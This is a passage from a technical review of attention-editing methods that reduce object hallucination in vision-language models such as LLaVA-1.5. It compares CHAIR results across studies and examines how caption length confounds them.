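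Lei and colleagues tested PAI's two steps separately on LLaVA-1.5. Boosting attention alone lowered CHAIRs from 56.6 to 54.8, and adding contrastive decoding lowered it to 54.0. Cheng and colleagues found a much larger fall with PAI, from 52.8 to 39.1, and Chen, Li and colleagues found an even larger one in their experiments on inert tokens. Differences this large must come partly from how each study set up PAI and generated the captions, so comparing results across studies can't show which method is best.

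SPIN assumes that heads with little image attention contribute to hallucination. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) tested this idea in LLaVA by ranking the heads in each layer by image attention. Suppressing the highest-ranked heads roughly doubled the hallucination rate, while suppressing the lowest-ranked heads reduced it considerably but also made the captions shorter and lowered their F1 score. Heads with little image attention evidently have other useful functions, such as tracking what the caption already mentions.

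*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, by Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, presents VisFlow, a method that narrows suppression to heads that attend too heavily to the system prompt or to the words just before the one being generated. VisFlow also strengthens attention to salient parts of the image.

### Gating heads by their effect on the word

Cheng and colleagues object to choosing heads by how much attention they give the image, because a high attention weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the generated word. The image's share of attention can also rise only because the text tokens' scores fall.

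They instead split each head's output exactly into two parts:

output = contribution from image tokens + contribution from text tokens

They call these parts the visual route and the text route. The effect of each route is the change in a word's log-probability when they remove that route from one head. Here is an invented head at the word "microwave":

| Routes left in place | Log-probability of "microwave" |
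|---|---|
| Both | −0.7 |
| Text only | −0.5 |
| Image only | −1.2 |

The visual route's effect is −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2, so what the head reads from the image makes "microwave" less likely. The text route's effect is −0.7 − (−1.2) = +0.5. The visual reliance index compares their sizes:

VRI = |visual effect| / (|visual effect| + |text effect|)

This head's VRI is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so the text has more influence than the image. Cheng and colleagues change only the heads with the lowest VRI, and only when the two effects have opposite signs. If the text supports the word and the image opposes it, as in the example, they multiply the text route by a factor between 0 and 0.5. If the reverse is true, they use a milder factor between 0.5 and 1. Removing every route separately would take too long, so they estimate all the effects from one run of the model and one gradient calculation per word.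 Generation still takes 2.3 times as long as normal.

With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs fell from 52.8 to 34.2 and its CHAIRi from 15.9 to 11.2. Recall rose from 77.3 to 77.8, and average caption length from 93 to 98. This is good evidence that hallucination really fell, because the captions cover just as many real objects as before.

But a further experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Cheng and colleagues consider it the hallmark of hallucination when a head's text contribution supports the current word and its visual contribution opposes it. Editing only the heads with this conflict lowered CHAIRs to 34.7, and editing only the heads with the opposite conflict lowered it almost as far, to 35.2. In the second group, the text contribution opposes the current word, so weakening it should make that word more likely, whether it is right or wrong. The improvement therefore can't come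 only from overruling language habits. Weakening text contributions in many kinds of head may have much the same effect, and a comparison with randomly chosen heads would test this.

### Intervening when the model is uncertain

Lei and colleagues argue that boosting the image for every word also amplifies irrelevant patches. Their method uses the logit lens to decode the model's prediction at each late layer and calculates its entropy, which is low when one word is almost certain and high when many words remain possible. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the next layer increases its attention scores for image tokens:

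sⱼ′ = sⱼ + |sⱼ| · wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of image token j before the softmax. The factor wⱼ depends on how similar that token is to the current text token at the lowest layer. In one test on yes-or-no questions, starting at layer 27 worked best.

The method is more selective about when to act than about where. The factor wⱼ is the sigmoid of a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so wⱼ always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even an unrelated patch therefore gets a sizeable boost. The current text token is also the last one the model has written, so before the model names a dog, it may be only "a", which gives little information about where to look.

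The results for LLaVA-1.5 are still much better than with the uniform boost. CHAIRs fell from 56.6 to 43.6 with the attention edit alone, and to 39.6 when contrastive decoding was added. In InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, the complete method lowered CHAIRs only from 54.2 to 52.8. The improvement in LLaVA-1.5 is surprising because *Devils in Middle Layers* found no benefit from boosting image attention in layers 27 to 31 for every word. The difference might arise because this method acts only on uncertain words, but the studies also used different edits and settings.

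Uncertainty can't reveal every error. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated a plane while its entropy stayed below the threshold, so the method did nothing. Lei and colleagues regard this as an inherent limit of using uncertainty as the trigger.

### Thirty-two heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B

Sandhu and colleagues examined more closely how editing selected heads changes captions. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 200 COCO photos and ranked its heads by how much less attention they gave the image at hallucinated words than at correct ones. They then removed shortlisted heads and some others, one at a time, and measured the change in the log-probability of the hallucinated words. All later experiments used the 32 heads with the largest effect, which were spread over 19 layers.

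Unlike the contrastive score, this screening step doesn't subtract the effect on correct words. Some of the 32 heads may therefore support object names in general.

The first of two edits adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable changes to the model's weights, to only the selected heads. During training, the model learned to prefer captions written by people over its own captions that contained hallucinated objects. The human captions in COCO are short, so the training also rewards brevity.

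The second edit, the grounding controller, works during text generation. It computes g, the average image attention mass of the 32 heads. If g is below 0.08, it lowers the score of every word in a list of COCO objects by 10 × (0.08 − g). At g = 0.03 the reduction is 0.5. The largest possible reduction is 0.8, which cuts the odds of an object word relative to words not on the list by a little more than half. The controller applies the same penalty to real and hallucinated objects.

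The table shows the results on 400 other photos.

| Version | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.370 | 0.156 | 61.1 |
| Controller only | 0.310 | 0.141 | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 0.265 | 0.104 | 27.6 |
| Adapter and controller | 0.230 | 0.096 | 29.6 |

With both edits, the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) fell by 38%, but the captions were less than half as long and object recall dropped from 0.78 to 0.70. For one kitchen photo, the edited model still mentioned the refrigerator and sink and no longer mentioned a nonexistent oven, but its caption was shorter and less fluent. The controller alone didn't shorten captions. It had a statistically significant effect on CHAIRs but not on CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

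To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained an identical adapter on 32 layer-matched random heads. On a separate set of 200 photos, CHAIRs was 0.100 with the selected heads and 0.400 with the random heads, which was no better than without an adapter. Training the selected heads was therefore more effective.

It is less clear what the selected heads are effective at. Training rewarded both fewer hallucinations and shorter captions, and the comparison doesn't include caption length for the random heads. If the model could learn brevity only through the selected heads, that could explain part of the difference. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there was only one random set and the same kind of adapter reached only 0.265 on the 400 photos, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance.

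### Comparing captions of similar length

Sandhu and colleagues then set the same token limit for every method, including SPIN and visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which compares the model's predictions for the real photo with those for a noisy copy.

| Token limit | Method | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Unedited | 0.280 | 0.107 | 49.5 |
| 64 | SPIN | 0.303 | 0.122 | 48.8 |
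| 64 | VCD | 0.290 | 0.130 | 48.8 |
| 64 | Adapter and controller | 0.215 | 0.091 | 27.9 |
| 80 | Unedited | 0.365 | 0.138 | 60.8 |
| 80 | SPIN | 0.368 | 0.142 | 58.4 |
| 80 | VCD | 0.385 | 0.148 | 60.4 |
| 80 | Adapter and controller | 0.230 | 0.096 | 29.6 |
| 128 | Unedited | 0.513 | 0.179 | 84.2 |
| 128 | SPIN | 0.475 | 0.179 | 78.2 |
| 128 | VCD | 0.510 | 0.195 | 84.0 |
| 128 | Adapter and controller | 0.215 | 0.092 | 43.7 |

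SPIN and VCD helped little or not at all. SPIN improved only CHAIRs at 128 tokens, where its captions were six words shorter and CHAIRi did not change. VCD made CHAIRi worse at every token limit. Sandhu and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their setup, but Yang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Lei and colleagues also found higher CHAIRs with VCD when LLaVA-1.5 wrote long captions.

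The edited model's measured advantage is 23% with a 64-token limit and 58% with a 128-token limit. This increase may reflect differences in caption length, because the limit caps length but doesn't equalize it. At 128 tokens, the unedited captions are almost twice as long as the edited ones.

A fairer comparison uses captions of similar length. The edited model's captions average 43.7 words with a 128-token limit, and the unedited model's average 49.5 words with a 64-token limit. In this comparison, the edited model's CHAIRs is 23% lower (0.215 versus 0.280) and its CHAIRi is 14% lower (0.092 versus 0.107). The match is rough, because the 64-token limit cuts off many of the unedited captions and they are still six words longer, but the comparison suggests that much of the 58% reduction comes from shorter captions, with a smaller real improvement in accuracy.

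### What a lower CHAIR score proves about the diagnosis

A lower CHAIR score shows that an edit changes which objects the model mentions. If editing random heads doesn't produce the same change, the selected heads have particular influence over those mentions. Neither result proves that the heads were malfunctioning before the edit. Penalizing all object words, for example, would lower the number of hallucinated objects even if every head were processing the image correctly.

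Recall and length stayed stable in the causal route gating experiment, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model just named fewer objects. But we can't conclude from this which theory of hallucination is right, because vision-aware head reinforcement achieved a similar improvement by strengthening heads that respond to the image, without targeting any harmful heads.

A better test of whether these heads specifically cause hallucinations would edit them at individual words. A researcher could keep the caption fixed up to a hallucinated object, edit the heads only at that word, and measure how much its probability changes. The same edit could then be made at a correct object with a similar position and initial probability. If the heads specifically cause hallucinations, the probability of the hallucinated word should fall much more than that of the correct one. Repeating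 the test with many random sets of heads from the same layers would show how much of the change depends on the chosen heads.

### Tests on newer models

Sandhu and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Lei and colleagues tested models of about the same age. Vision-aware head reinforcement has been tested on LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5. Cheng and colleagues tested causal route gating on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with POPE. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 91.5% in the random setting and from 82.8% to 87.0% in the adversarial one. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so these gains don't show whether the model's long captions improved.

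Sun and colleagues provide the broadest caption results, with a limit of 256 tokens:

| Model | CHAIRs, unedited | CHAIRs, AIR | CHAIRi, unedited | CHAIRi, AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 31.2 | 22.5 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 25.7 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.0 | 29.3 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 32.9 | 25.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-4.5B | 42.4 | 25.8 | 11.6 | 6.9 |

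The edit lowered both CHAIRs and CHAIRi in every model, so its effect isn't limited to LLaVA-1.5. The improvement looks most convincing in DeepSeek-VL2 and the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, where the two scores fell by similar proportions. In the largest model, CHAIRi barely fell.

In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, CHAIRs fell by almost a quarter but CHAIRi by less than a tenth, as one would expect if the captions mentioned fewer objects and the remaining mentions were only slightly more accurate. If errors were independent, the Qwen2.5-VL figures would correspond to a drop from about 4.8 to 3.8 object mentions per caption. This estimate is rough because errors are not independent, and the results for these models don't include the caption length or recall needed to check it.
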